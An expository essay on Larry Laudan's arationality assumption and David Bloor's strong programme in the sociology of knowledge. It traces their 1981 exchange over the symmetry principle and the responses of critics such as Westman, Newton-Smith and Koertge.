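# Laudan's arationality assumption and his exchange with Bloor

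## The dispute over which beliefs sociology may explain

Larry Laudan and David Bloor disagreed about whether sociologists have anything left to explain when someone believes something for good reasons. Laudan, an American philosopher of science, thought they did not. In 1977 he proposed the arationality assumption, a rule under which sociology may explain a belief only if the belief's rational merits do not explain it. Bloor, of the University of Edinburgh, held that well-founded beliefs also have causes for sociologists to investigate. His approach, the strong programme in the sociology of knowledge, seeks causes for all beliefs, including true and rational ones. The two debated each other directly in a journal in 1981, and both were still writing about the matter in the 1990s.

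*Racionální a sociální* (Benda 2014), a Czech doctoral thesis on the quarrel, illustrates the difference with an example. Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist whose mistaken theory of heredity became official doctrine under Stalin. Under the older approach, a sociologist could ask what social conditions led biologists to accept his theory, but had nothing to ask about Einstein's theory of relativity, because physicists seemed to have accepted it on the basis of arguments and measurements. Bloor wanted sociologists to ask the question in both cases, and he could still grant that the physicists had good reasons. He and Laudan disagree about whether citing those reasons completes the explanation, or whether someone should still ask why those physicists, at that time, counted such things as good reasons and gave them the weight they did.

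### The older division of labour

Bloor opposed a restriction that sociologists had placed on themselves. In an essay in *Scientific Knowledge Socialized* (Hronszky, Feher and Dajka, 1988), the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse traces it to Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology. Durkheim asked why the members of a society treat its ideas of time, space, number and cause as binding on everyone, and answered that these ideas carry the authority of the society itself. He applied this explanation to traditional societies but not to modern science. Hesse gives two reasons. His theory drew on an evolutionary picture of human history that itself rested on natural science, so a social explanation of that science seemed likely to undermine the theory. He also considered scientific method the highest form of knowledge yet reached, and so beyond useful criticism in his own day.

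Karl Mannheim, who did much to found the sociology of knowledge between the wars, turned the restriction into a condition. In *Ideology and utopia*, Mannheim (1954) allows social causes only where thought has not followed a course of its own. In a passage that Bloor later quoted, he discusses the "existential" determination of thought, meaning its dependence on the thinker's place in society. He regarded this dependence as demonstrated in fields where one can show that knowledge did not develop by "immanent laws", that it did not follow from the nature of things or from purely logical possibilities, and that no "inner dialectic" drove it. An inner dialectic is, roughly, the way one idea leads to the next through its own content, as the proof of one theorem opens the way to another.

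Read strictly, Mannheim's sentence covers only where social determination counts as proven, and leaves open whether social causes are also at work elsewhere. But Bloor read it as a boundary, and it seems to have worked as one in practice, since Benda recounts that the classical sociologists of knowledge left science alone or at most explained its errors. Robert Merton's sociology of science did not fill this gap, because he studied science as an institution and did not try to explain what scientists believed.

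Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, drew a similar division. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions*, Lakatos (1970) defines internal and external history relative to a methodology, which is a philosophical theory of what makes scientific work rational. Internal history covers whatever the methodology can explain by showing that it was rational for scientists to accept or reject what they did. External history covers the rest, which Lakatos was content to leave to psychology and sociology. Schindler points out in *Beyond footnotes* that historians ordinarily use the terms differently, with internal history meaning developments within science and external history meaning its relations with society. In Lakatos's sense, even a quarrel inside a laboratory could be external history if no rule of method accounts for it.

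What is left for sociology to explain therefore depends on the methodology one adopts. Schindler takes two illustrations from Lakatos. An inductivist, who lets scientists accept only hard facts and generalisations from them, can explain Kepler's step from Tycho Brahe's observations to elliptical orbits as rational, but can say little about why scientists collected some facts and ignored others. A conventionalist, who holds that scientists sort facts into the simplest coherent system, can account for the Copernican revolution, but cannot explain why anyone backed a system before its advantages were clear.

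In Lakatos's own methodology, the unit is the research programme, a series of theories that scientists build around a fixed core of ideas. He considered a programme to be progressing while its successive theories predicted new facts. He preferred methodologies that leave little for external history to explain, and expected that with a better theory of rationality internal history would "reclaim ground from external history". On this scheme, sociologists cannot know what they have to explain until philosophers have finished their work, and they have less to explain as philosophy improves.

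In his paper in the volume of Hronszky and colleagues, Bloor treats Mannheim, Lakatos and Laudan as holding the same position in different words. The grouping is fair on the main point, since all three bring in the sociologist where thought has departed from its proper course. But it fits Lakatos less well than Bloor allows. Schindler notes that Lakatos did not think philosophy had to explain the beliefs of individual scientists. Laudan's rule, however, is about the beliefs that people hold.

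### Laudan and Bloor

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* counts Laudan, with Thomas Kuhn, Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, among the philosophers who in the 1960s and 1970s used the history of science to argue that the accepted accounts of scientific method did not fit the way scientists had worked. He did not defend a timeless logic of science. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Laudan judged scientific progress by how effectively theories solve problems in their context, and on this basis proposed new programmes for the history and sociology of science. He also criticised Lakatos there for being willing to alter the historical record where it undermined a philosophical point, and objected to inventing beliefs that no historical figure had held.

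Laudan was still a rationalist in the sense relevant to this dispute, because he held that good reasons suffice to explain a rational belief. Benda, who also counts Karl Popper, Michael Polanyi and Lakatos as rationalists, adds that such philosophers do not go on to ask what caused people to have those reasons.

Bloor told Briatte (2007), in *Interview with David Bloor*, that he took a first degree in mathematics and philosophy, did postgraduate work in the philosophy of science with Hesse at Cambridge, and then moved to experimental psychology, which at Cambridge meant perception, learning and motor skills. Edinburgh had set up a Science Studies Unit after the biologist C. H. Waddington suggested that science students should learn something about science and society. Bloor joined it at about twenty-four, in his first job. He was, roughly speaking, the philosopher, alongside Barry Barnes,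 a former research chemist who served as the sociologist, and Steven Shapin, a biologist by training who served as the historian.

The three of them had to invent their courses from scratch, and the strong programme came out of their conversations, although Bloor named it and the other two seldom used the name. Bloor attributes the programme's focus on causes to their shared scientific training. He thinks a group of humanists who liked interpreting meanings would have produced something quite different.

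### The four tenets of the strong programme

Bloor first sketched the strong programme in a 1973 article on the sociology of mathematics and set it out in full in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). The word "strong" refers to the range of beliefs the programme tries to explain. The older practice explained everyday beliefs and discredited science but not successful science, and Bloor called it the "sociology of error" or the weak programme.

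Freedman (2005) explains in *Naturalized epistemology, or what the Strong Programme can't explain* that "knowledge" here means whatever people take to be knowledge. It covers beliefs that a community collectively endorses, but not one person's private opinion. A sociologist can therefore study what a community knows without first deciding whether the community is right.

SOCI 325's *The 'strong programme' and scientific anti-realism*, a set of university lecture slides, quotes the four tenets that Bloor's book sets out for any sociology of knowledge. The first, causality, requires sociologists to look for the conditions that bring about belief or states of knowledge. The second, impartiality, requires them to explain both sides of the divisions between true and false, rational and irrational, and successful and unsuccessful. The third, symmetry, requires the same types of cause to explain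 both sides, for example true beliefs and false ones. The fourth, reflexivity, requires that sociologists be able in principle to explain sociology in the same way, because otherwise the discipline would be "a standing refutation of its own theories".

Impartiality and symmetry are easy to confuse, and much of the dispute depends on the difference. Suppose a historian explains one chemist's true belief by the evidence and a rival's false belief by loyalty to an old teacher. The historian has been impartial, because both beliefs are explained. But the explanations are of different types, and if the historian chose them because one belief was true and the other false, that breaks the symmetry principle. The principle allows that evidence may help explain the false belief and loyalty the true one. Bloor's "say" marks truth and falsity as an example, and he and his critics took the symmetry principle,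 which Laudan attacked, to cover rational and irrational beliefs as well.

Bloor's symmetry principle calls for equal curiosity about true and false beliefs, which makes sense only if some beliefs are true and others false. It does not make all beliefs equally good. Critics have often charged Bloor with that view, and he rejected it when he spoke to Briatte.

Readers have misunderstood the causality tenet at least as often. Its wording is plain enough: "Naturally there will be other types of causes apart from social ones", and these cooperate with the social ones in bringing about belief. Bloor's 1984 conference paper identifies some of them. People have a natural capacity to register what is probable in their surroundings and respond to it, which is a subject for the psychology of learning. Sociology studies the conventions through which they express that capacity. Bloor adds that scientists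 do not attend to their interests instead of to nature. On his account, interests and conventions are among the means by which a group gives its experience of nature a shared meaning.

The first tenet therefore allows an instrument reading to be among the causes of a physicist's belief. Benda nonetheless finds that some Czech handbooks describe the strong programme as a purely social explanation of knowledge. In the 2007 interview, Bloor called it "completely indefensible" to read the programme as saying that scientists are "not influenced by the world or by evidence".

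Bloor did hold a further view, set out by Freedman, that helps explain the misreading. He and Barnes think that all standards of good reasoning come from human social interaction, and that no higher standard shows some of them to be the really rational ones. On this view, evidence can persuade a scientist, but what counts as good evidence depends on what a community has come to accept. Bloor ends the conference paper with the same idea, writing that where the force of reason is not animal instinct, it is "the force of society mislocated and mystified". This goes well beyond the first tenet. One could accept that all beliefs have causes, including social ones, and still doubt that the authority of a sound argument is really social authority.

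### Chronology of the exchange

Benda starts from the 1981 papers because nearly all the later arguments for and against the strong programme already appear in them. Later writers, such as Feher (1996), often cite the two papers by their reprint date, so "Laudan 1984" may refer to the 1981 text.

- **1977:** Laudan publishes *Progress and Its Problems*, which contains the arationality assumption.
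- **1981:** Laudan criticises the strong programme in "The Pseudo-Science of Science?", and Bloor replies in "The Strengths of the Strong Programme". Both papers appear in the same volume of *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*.
- **1982:** Laudan answers Bloor's reply.
- **1984:** J. R. Brown reprints the two papers of 1981 in a collection, *Scientific Rationality: The Sociological Turn*.
- **August 1984, printed 1988:** Bloor gives "Rationalism, Supernaturalism, and the Sociology of Knowledge" at a conference in Veszprém, Hungary. He likens rationalist history of science to church history that looked for worldly causes only behind heresy.
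- **1991:** Bloor adds an afterword, "Attacks on the Strong Programme", to the second edition of *Knowledge and Social Imagery*.
- **1996:** Laudan reprints his 1981 paper in *Beyond Positivism and Relativism* with a new appendix. In it, as Feher reports, he calls Bloor's reply instructive in several ways and says that his original uneasiness persists.

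## What the arationality assumption says

Laudan states the arationality assumption in the seventh chapter of *Progress and Its Problems*. He writes that sociologists of knowledge may explain beliefs "if and only if those beliefs cannot be explained in terms of their ...". In the previous chapter, on the history of ideas, he makes a related claim about actions, which the philosopher Newton-Smith (1981) quotes in *The Rationality of Science*. Laudan says that if a thinker has acted rationally, "we need inquire no further" into why he did so, but he wants a further explanation when the thinker does something irrational, "even if he believes it to be rational".

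The words "if and only if" mean that sociologists may explain a belief when its merits do not explain it, and are prohibited from doing so otherwise. Most of the dispute with Bloor is about the prohibition.

The rule for beliefs and the statement about actions can conflict. Suppose a young physicist accepts the best-supported theory only because the head of her department favours it. She has done the rational thing, so her choice needs no further explanation under the statement about actions. But the theory's merits do not explain her belief, so the rule allows a sociologist to ask why she holds it. Laudan needs the rule's wording here, because otherwise a belief that matched the evidence by luck would count as explained.

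### Arational, irrational, false and unreasoned beliefs

For the purposes of the rule, a belief is arational when its rational merits do not explain why someone holds it. This includes more than irrational beliefs. Laudan's list of cases for sociologists includes a scientist who chooses between two equally adequate research traditions. Her choice is not irrational, but the reasons do not explain it because they are evenly balanced.

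An irrational belief goes against the balance of reasons, or rests on something that is not a reason to believe it. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), his reply to a 1978 symposium on the book, Laudan notes that accepting Lysenko's theories might have helped a biologist's career in Stalin's Russia, but that this is not a sound reason to think them correct. He calls it irrational to accept any belief because doing so serves interests other than cognitive interests like understanding or reliable knowledge.

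False beliefs can be rational. Laudan holds that sixteenth-century astronomers had better reason to accept Ptolemy's system, with the earth at rest, than that of Copernicus. An astronomer of 1550 who believed that the sun goes round the earth therefore held a false belief for good reasons, and under the rule a sociologist has nothing to explain. True beliefs can also be irrational. Laudan says it was irrational to accept Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1930s, although it is now rational to accept a rather similar theory. Under the rule, sociologists could study Wegener's early followers even though they were closer to the truth than their opponents. Bloor's label "sociology of error" therefore does not quite fit what Laudan proposed.

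A belief is arational if the person who holds it did not adopt it on the basis of reasons she already had. A child may pick up from the talk around her that the earth goes round the sun, and never think about it again. Her belief is true and supported by excellent evidence, but it is arational because the evidence played no part in her coming to hold it.

### Rationality as the solving of problems

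To apply the rule, we must be able to tell how rational a belief is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Laudan defined rationality in terms of progress, whereas philosophers had usually done the reverse. He measured progress by solved problems rather than by nearness to the truth. He argued that it is irrational to pursue a goal if we do not know how to reach it, could not recognise having reached it, and cannot tell whether we are getting closer. In his view, true scientific theories are such a goal.

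Laudan holds that a theory solves a problem if a description of the puzzling fact follows logically from the theory together with the starting conditions. The theory need not be true. Scientists still grant, for example, that Ptolemy's theory solved the problem of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. *Scientific Rationality and Progress* (Moser 1991) describes Laudan's three kinds of empirical problem. A problem is solved if some theory has solved it, unsolved if no theory has, and anomalous for a particular theory if that theory has failed to solve it but a rival has succeeded.

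A theory can also have conceptual problems, such as a clash with a well-founded view of what matter or causation is. Copernicus's theory had one because its moving earth contradicted the accepted physics. A theory's overall effectiveness is its solved problems minus its anomalies and conceptual problems, all weighted by importance. Laudan counts only problems posed by facts that people have already observed, which keeps the number finite.

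The theories to compare belong to research traditions, long-lived families of theories that share assumptions about their subject and how to study it. Laudan argues that scientists should accept the tradition with the best overall record so far, but may rationally pursue, meaning work on, one that is solving problems faster. Suppose an old tradition has a balance of fifty solved problems and gains one a decade, while a new one has ten and gains five a decade. Laudan would have scientists accept the old one and allow them to work on the new one. In *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, Von Eckardt (1990) criticises Laudan's condition for pursuit, paying particular attention to a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing.

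The distinction has odd results when one applies the rule to the Copernicans. The historian Westman (1981) counts ten of them between 1543 and 1600, including Kepler and Galileo, in *Towards a Richer Model of Man*, a contribution to the same symposium. All ten both worked on the theory and accepted it. By Laudan's measure, it was rational for them to work on it but not to accept it, so the rule lets a sociologist explain why Galileo believed Copernicus but not why he worked on the theory. The rule also bars a sociologist from explaining why Jesuit astronomers preferred Tycho Brahe's compromise, which kept the earth at rest, because their preference was rational.

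Westman found this implausible. Laudan accepted the verdict but denied that it counted against him, because whether it is rational to accept a theory depends on the evidence and arguments available at the time. A theory's later success does not show that its first believers had sufficient grounds.

Laudan's point about hindsight is sound, but Westman's further complaint is harder to answer. Laudan says that the evidence for Copernicus changed "dramatically" but does not say when. If the change came with Newton in about 1686, everyone who accepted the theory in the preceding 143 years was irrational. Under the rule, the date determines which Copernicans sociologists may study.

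### The argument for the rule

Laudan's case comes down to three steps.

1. If good reasons explain why someone holds a belief, they explain it sufficiently.
2. A belief that already has a sufficient explanation does not need a social one.
3. Historians must therefore appraise a belief's rational merits before sociologists can know whether they have anything to explain.

Everyday practice supports the claim that good reasons are enough to explain a belief. Once we see that someone acted sensibly, we usually stop asking why, and we turn to psychologists only when the behaviour makes no sense. Newton-Smith thinks this habit itself needs explaining. He argues that everyone has an interest in reasoning well, since people who never adjusted their beliefs to experience would not survive for long. We take this interest for granted and ask about other interests only when someone reasons badly. On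 this account, good reasons do explain a belief, but only given the shared interest, which we leave unstated.

Newton-Smith also insists that a belief's merits explain why someone holds it only if the person holds it because of those merits. To explain why physicists adopted a new theory, one must show that they had the goal in question, that the new theory served it better on the evidence then available, that they saw this, and that seeing it made them change. He illustrates the point with Thomas Young's wave theory of light, which most scientists ignored in the early 1800s. Some historians attribute this to hero-worship of Newton. A rationalist who wants to defend those scientists must show that Young's theory was then inferior to Newton's and that they saw this.

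The claim that a sufficient explanation makes a social one unnecessary is weaker. Westman reports that Laudan relied here on John Stuart Mill, who argued that nobody can list all the antecedents of an event, so an adequate explanation picks out the most important ones. But which ones are most important depends on what one wants to know. In Newton-Smith's example, an insurance inspector blames a fire on a short circuit and does not mention oxygen, though the fire needed both. Similarly, a chemist's evidence may explain why she accepted one theory over its rival without explaining why her society has an institution devoted to such questions, or why she adopted its goals. Newton-Smith points out that the need for these further explanations arises with rational scientists as much as with irrational ones. Defenders of underdetermination go further and deny that evidence ever singles out one theory.

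If both claims held, appraisal would have to come first, but its result would depend, as in Lakatos's scheme, on the appraiser's theory of rationality. Newton believed in absolute space, a fixed framework that exists independently of the things in it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach counted only observations and experiments as evidence, and so explained Newton's belief by outside influences. Newton-Smith notes that someone who also counts agreement with metaphysical theories as evidence might find the belief rational. Laudan does count such agreement. Sociologists could therefore be allowed to explain the belief under Reichenbach's theory but not under Laudan's, even though the facts about Newton are the same.

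### What sociologists may still study

The rule does not affect the sociology of scientific institutions, such as laboratories and learned societies, because that work does not try to explain what scientists believe. Laudan lets sociologists explain why a scientist accepts a tradition that is less adequate than its rival, pursues a theory that is making no progress, or gives a problem more or less weight than it deserves. They may also explain beliefs held without reasons, and choices between equally good traditions. Newton-Smith also concedes, as rationalists generally do, that social factors may affect how quickly a good theory wins acceptance.

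Laudan also allows sociologists to study the conditions under which reasoning flourishes. Scientists could hardly choose rationally between theories in a society that suppressed discussion of the alternatives. The sociologist would explain what made it possible for people to follow good reasons, and those reasons would explain which theory they chose. In practice the two explanations may be hard to separate, and Westman notes that Laudan acknowledged a "continuous interpenetration" of rational and social factors.

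How much this leaves for sociology depends on how often people are rational. Newton-Smith sums up the rationalist view as "sociology is only for deviants", and says that rationalists expect sociology's share to be small. That describes Lakatos better than Laudan, who told the 1978 symposium that rational explanations fail "often". Laudan even thought it remarkable that people make rational choices at all, given the forces acting on them.

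Laudan invites sociologists to study what determines the weight that scientists give to problems, because class, nationality and finance seem likely to influence it. This concession may weaken his position more than he intended, because the weights are part of his measure of rationality. If social pressures set them, then social pressures help determine which theory is the rational choice. Laudan can reply that each problem has a weight it deserves, and that sociologists explain only departures from it. He then needs an account of how much weight a problem deserves, and his critics did not find a workable one in the book.

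The rule also permits sociological explanations in too many cases. When someone's reasons don't explain a belief, the explanation may be carelessness, a hunch or a lack of interest, and Newton-Smith sees no reason to leave every such case to sociologists. Laudan seems to have agreed by 1981, when he wrote that historians should turn in such cases to other explanations, "often of a psychological or socio-economic kind".

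### A rule about research

Laudan offers the rule as advice about research. He claims that when a belief has good reasons behind it, researchers need not look for its social causes and would probably learn little by doing so, but he does not deny that it may have them. Westman therefore treats the decision to stop listing causes as a methodological rule.

A single rational belief with a demonstrable social cause would therefore not refute Laudan, but a series of informative social explanations of rational beliefs would count heavily against him, because he defends the rule partly by pointing to sociology's poor record. Westman reports that Laudan called the sociology of scientific belief "exegetically bankrupt", thought concepts such as social class too crude, and held that most scientific beliefs have no social significance. A poor record justifies doubts about a field while it lasts, but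 it is no proof that sociologists will never explain a rational belief well. Laudan was also writing only a year after Bloor had set out the strong programme in full.

Westman offered two explanations to show what Laudan's rule would discourage. One concerns Rheticus, the first follower of Copernicus. A love of cosmic harmony cannot explain why Rheticus accepted the theory, because others with the same love, such as John Dee, did not accept it. Westman noted instead that Rheticus's father was executed for sorcery when the boy was fourteen, and conjectured that Rheticus found a substitute father in Copernicus. Laudan replied that this might be correct, but that it would make Rheticus's acceptance irrational. If so, the case does not count against Laudan, because his rule leaves irrational beliefs open to such explanations.

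Westman's other explanation is a better test. Most sixteenth-century astronomers used Copernicus's mathematical models and ignored the moving earth, which was rational by Laudan's measure. Westman attributes their caution to their jobs. University astronomers taught elementary mathematics and prepared almanacs, while questions about the physical world belonged to the professors of philosophy, and differences in status and pay reinforced the division. He argues that attitudes changed as individuals left the universities for royal courts, where those restrictions did not apply. If he is right, we can learn something about a rational belief from a social explanation that we would not learn from the evidence alone. But the evidence for Copernicus was also improving, and Westman's summary does not separate its influence from that of the move to the courts.

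Newton-Smith applied the same test to Bloor. He thought the symmetry principle, taken as advice about method, should be judged by its results, which he found "few and far between".

### Early objections

The book attracted wide attention. McMullin (1979) published a twenty-two-page review in *Philosophy of Science*, and *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, which later printed the exchange with Bloor, ran a *Review symposium* (1979). The publisher quotes a *Physics Today* reviewer who praised the book for preserving scientific rationality "in the presence of social influence".

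Barry Barnes, Bloor's colleague at Edinburgh, reviewed Laudan's book in "Vicissitudes of Belief" (1979) and rejected the idea that appraisal should come first. In a passage that Newton-Smith quotes, Barnes accepts that sociologists will go on judging some beliefs better than others, but says that these judgements have "no relevance to the task of sociological explanation". Newton-Smith answers that nobody can find out what people believe without assessing, to some extent, whether their beliefs are true. This may show that sociologists cannot avoid all appraisal, but it does not show what Laudan needs, which is that they should stop work when the appraisal is favourable.

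McMullin (1981) looked for a position between the two sides. He criticised both the presumption of standard rationality he found in Lakatos and Laudan and the Edinburgh principle that social explanation has no limits. He separated epistemic factors from non-epistemic ones and divided the epistemic factors into standard and non-standard, so that scientists who depart from the usual scientific reasons may still have reasons for what they do.

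The philosopher Noretta Koertge objected that Laudan had made rationality too easy. In *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, her contribution to the 1978 symposium, she argued that on his account "every crank is successful". If a scientist may choose both the problems and the standards for solving them, any theory can be made to look good. The arationality assumption would also become useless, since every belief would count as rational and sociologists would have none left to explain. Laudan replied that although methods change over time, people are not free to adopt whichever they like. Within a given period, some methods have better arguments behind them than others, and scientists must judge rival theories by the best method available.

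That reply leads to the charge that Laudan's historical view of rationality undercuts his rule. If standards of good reasoning change from one period to another, their history seems a proper subject for sociologists, and an argument for excluding sociologists from the study of rational beliefs might exclude historians too. Laudan could apply his rule again and say that scientists changed their standards for good reasons. He also had a measure that he thought valid for every period, the balance of solved problems. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty with judging past scientists by our own idea of success, whatever their goals were. Such a judgement may show that they made progress without explaining their decisions.

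Newton-Smith's remedy is to judge scientists by the methods of their own time and by their other beliefs. He imagines an astronomer before Copernicus who argues that there are seven planets because there are seven virtues. The argument is worthless today, but it could be a reason for someone who believed that God had made the heavens and human beings to mirror each other. Newton-Smith would explain the astronomer's belief by that reasoning, without appealing to sociology. Laudan could adopt this remedy only by giving up part of his companion statement, because the beliefs of a thinker who reasoned well from mistaken standards would no longer need further explanation.

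## Three versions of symmetry: true, rational and successful beliefs

Laudan examined Bloor's principles in "The Pseudo-Science of Science?", the 1981 paper that opened their exchange. He had few objections to three of the strong programme's four tenets. He agreed that beliefs have causes, and he thought impartiality and reflexivity followed from that. But he considered the symmetry principle a strong form of relativism about knowledge, and he divided it into three claims before attacking it.

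Laudan distinguished three versions of symmetry, and Feher reproduces his wording. Epistemic symmetry is the thesis that the same types of cause explain true and false beliefs. Rational symmetry is the same thesis about rational and irrational beliefs, and pragmatic symmetry is the same thesis about successful and unsuccessful ones. Laudan accepted epistemic symmetry and rejected the other two.

He could do this consistently because, as Shahryari (2022) points out in *The Strong Program and Asymmetrical Explanation of the History of Science*, none of these claims requires the others. Suppose a historian says that Ptolemy's followers believed the earth stood still, and that modern astronomers believe it moves, in both cases because of the evidence available to them. She keeps to epistemic symmetry, since she explains a false belief and a true one by the same type of cause. If she then attributes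 an astrologer's careless belief to vanity alone, she breaks rational symmetry, even if that belief happens to be true.

### Why Laudan conceded the point about truth

Laudan accepted epistemic symmetry because we can never be certain that a general theory is true, a point he credited to David Hume and Karl Popper. Hume argued that past cases do not guarantee the next one, and Popper argued that a theory can survive tests without being proved. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, covers every body in the universe at every time, and physicists have examined only a few of those bodies. Laudan granted that truth would matter to the explanation of beliefs if we could establish it, but he gave it no role because we cannot.

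The concession did little to weaken Laudan's position, because the arationality assumption concerns a belief's rational merits, not its truth. Bloor's own grounds for symmetry were similar. According to Shahryari's *A Tension in the Strong Program* (2021), the rationale for the symmetry principle is that later scientists may overturn our current theories, so those theories are an unsafe guide to the kind of explanation a past belief needs.

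But Laudan's argument does not quite establish epistemic symmetry, because it covers general theories and leaves out particular observations, many of which we can check. Galileo believed that the moon has mountains partly because of the mountains themselves, along with his telescope, his drawings and his beliefs about how telescopes work. Percival Lowell believed that he saw canals on Mars, but canals cannot be part of the explanation because there were none. So the truth of an observation can make a difference to its causes. A defender of symmetry could answer that the same types of cause, namely light, instruments and expectations, were at work in both cases.

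Popper thought that a counterexample can refute a general theory, so we might know that some theories are false without knowing that any are true. Bloor rejected this in his 1984 conference paper, following the physicist Pierre Duhem. Scientists test a theory together with many other assumptions, and when a prediction fails they can blame one of those instead. For example, some chemists believed that metals give off a substance called phlogiston when they burn. The burnt metal weighed more than the original, which counted against some versions of the theory but supported one in which water enters the metal as the phlogiston leaves.

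Other critics of Bloor did not share Laudan's view on this point. Shahryari lists Newton-Smith, Antony Flew, Bruno Latour and Tim Lewens among those who argued that a belief's truth or success can affect how we should explain it.

Laudan also had to explain why uncertainty about rationality does not have the same consequence as uncertainty about truth. He admitted that nobody has found universal criteria of rationality, but thought he did not need them, because rational symmetry is false if rational beliefs demonstrably arise differently from irrational ones in even one sense of "rational".

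### The argument from reasoning

Laudan chose a sense of "rational" that he considered familiar, in which a belief is rational if the person can give reasons for it and can show that she had them before she adopted it. He says such beliefs result from "a process of ratiocination and reflection". As worded, the definition covers any reasoned belief, that is, any belief adopted because of reasons the believer already had, whether good or bad. Bloor and Feher both accuse Laudan of changing his definition as he goes along, but the argument is easiest to follow if we hold it fixed.

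Laudan begins from the premise that people reach some beliefs by reasoning and others without it, which he thought nobody would dispute. For example, one person may believe that a mushroom is poisonous because she checked a field guide, and another because he has feared mushrooms since childhood. Feher disputes the premise because she suspects that nobody accepts even a trivial belief without some reason, though she leaves the question to psychologists. If she is right, Laudan cannot contrast reasoned beliefs with unreasoned ones.

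He then says that the two kinds of belief have different causes, because only one involves reasoning. Freedman gives an example that supports him. She gets out of bed, sees a bird on the windowsill and believes without reflection that it is there. The next day she recalls that she was wide awake, the sun was out, nothing blocked her view and she heard the bird chirp, and she concludes that she formed the belief reliably. Her belief about the bird is the same, but her standards of reliability are now one of its causes.

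However, Freedman holds that both beliefs were rational for her to hold. Her example shows that reflection makes a causal difference, but that difference does not match the ordinary distinction between rational and irrational beliefs. Laudan's definition would wrongly classify her first belief as irrational unless seeing the bird counts as having a reason.

The next premise is that different causal processes need different explanations. Laudan supports it by pointing out that scientists readily use different models when causes appear to operate differently. He concludes that we should explain beliefs caused by good reasons by citing those reasons, and explain beliefs caused directly by social or psychological forces in some other way. He thinks the symmetry principle rules this out, and that a principle implying that reasoning never influences what people believe does not deserve to be taken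 seriously.

The weak point is the step from different explanations to different types of explanation. A doctor may explain one patient's fever by an infection and another's by heatstroke. Whether these explanations differ in type depends on how finely we sort causes. They do if we sort by what set off the fever, but not if we count anything that raises body temperature as one type.

Bloor's principle has the same difficulty, which Freedman stresses. She asks whether a commitment to a standard of evidence is the same type of cause as a grudge or a mind-altering drug, and points out that Bloor and Barnes never worked out a classification of causes. If "social" is a single type that covers all of these, almost any explanation satisfies the symmetry principle, so the principle is not very informative. If the types are narrow enough to separate evidence from grudges, Laudan's objection has force.

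According to Shahryari, Laudan would have considered rational symmetry defensible if Bloor had worked out a sociological model of reasons. Bloor later tried to supply one, but this created a new problem for his complaint against the rationalists.

### The argument from success

Against pragmatic symmetry, Laudan argued that scientists hold many of their beliefs because those beliefs have worked in practice. An explanation that ignored this success would therefore leave out one of the causes of those beliefs. Laudan thought the symmetry principle committed Bloor to ignoring it.

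Since Laudan judges theories by the problems they solve, this adds little to the argument from reasoning. On his view, a scientist who accepts a theory because it works already has a good reason.

The argument also treats success and a person's belief in it as the same thing. People can be persuaded only by a success they know about, so an experiment in 1950 cannot explain why anyone accepted a theory in 1930. They can also be persuaded by a success that never happened. For centuries, physicians bled their patients and took recoveries as evidence that the treatment worked. A modern physician trusts antibiotics because she has seen patients recover. Antibiotics work against bacterial infections, and bleeding did most patients no good, but in both cases the physician's judgement that the treatment had worked helped to cause her belief in it, which fits pragmatic symmetry rather well.

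Bloor granted that practical success influences scientists, so he did not need this example. He added only that scientists have to judge whether a theory has succeeded, and that they often disagree.

### Bloor's reply

In "The Strengths of the Strong Programme", Bloor accepts that some beliefs are rational and others irrational, and that the two may turn out to have different causes. He says that Laudan's argument would work only if the symmetry principle required an identical causal explanation for every belief. Bloor asks inquirers to stay open to every kind of cause, whatever they think of the belief, which still allows them to find different causes in different cases.

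Bloor continued to distinguish between the same types of cause and the same causes. Shahryari finds this distinction in Bloor's 2004 work and in *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011), his history of rival British and German theories of the aircraft wing. The Germans accepted the circulation theory, while the British held to a discontinuity theory. Bloor says of his explanations of the two groups that "the same variables are involved, but the variables have different values". If training was one of these variables, for instance, differences in how the two countries trained their specialists might help explain why they disagreed. Shahryari contrasts this with a history in Lakatos's style, which might explain the Germans' acceptance by good reasons and the British resistance by economic pressure or bad philosophy.

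Whether the reply answers Laudan depends on how strong the symmetry principle is meant to be. Two geologists in the 1930s might both reject continental drift, one after studying Wegener's evidence and finding it too weak, the other after taking her professor's word for it.

Nobody defends the version of symmetry that requires identical causes, under which a historian would have to tell the same story about both geologists. A second version requires the same types of cause to appear in both explanations, so evidence and trust in authority must each have played some part in both beliefs. This is the most natural reading of Bloor's original wording, that the same types of cause "would explain" beliefs of both kinds. It is open to Laudan's objection, since the professor's opinion may have had no influence on the geologist who studied the evidence. The objection does not apply to the third version,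 which Bloor gives in his reply. There, the historian must look for both types of cause in both cases, but may report that she found only evidence in one of them.

So Bloor's reply succeeds against the argument from reasoning, but it also weakens the principle to a rule about where to look, which cannot show that every belief has social causes. Bloor thinks that every belief does, and that a complete account of scientific knowledge needs sociology, but he has to argue for this separately.

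Laudan could have accepted much of the weaker principle. He had already paraphrased the symmetry principle in his paper as advice to consider whatever causal mechanisms help explain a belief, regardless of its status, which is close to what Bloor then said he meant. Applying Laudan's definition of rational belief even requires some of this open-mindedness, because a historian cannot tell whether the first geologist's reasons produced her belief without considering whether something else did, such as a wish to please her professor.

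Laudan and Bloor would still disagree about what a historian should do once she had found good reasons for a belief. Under the arationality assumption, there is then no work left for a sociologist. Bloor would have her keep looking for social causes, as she would if the reasons had been bad. His weaker principle therefore survives the 1981 argument and still conflicts with Laudan's 1977 rule.

Some sociologists and philosophers did hold the principle Laudan attacked, and they stated symmetry in stronger terms than Bloor did in his reply. Shahryari quotes the philosopher Martin Kusch, who extended Bloor's approach to the history of philosophy. Kusch tells sociologists never to explain the acceptance of a view by what it is rational or true to believe, and to seek social explanations in every case. According to Iseda's *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, the sociologist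 Harry Collins held that sociologists should treat the natural world as if it did not affect our perception of it.

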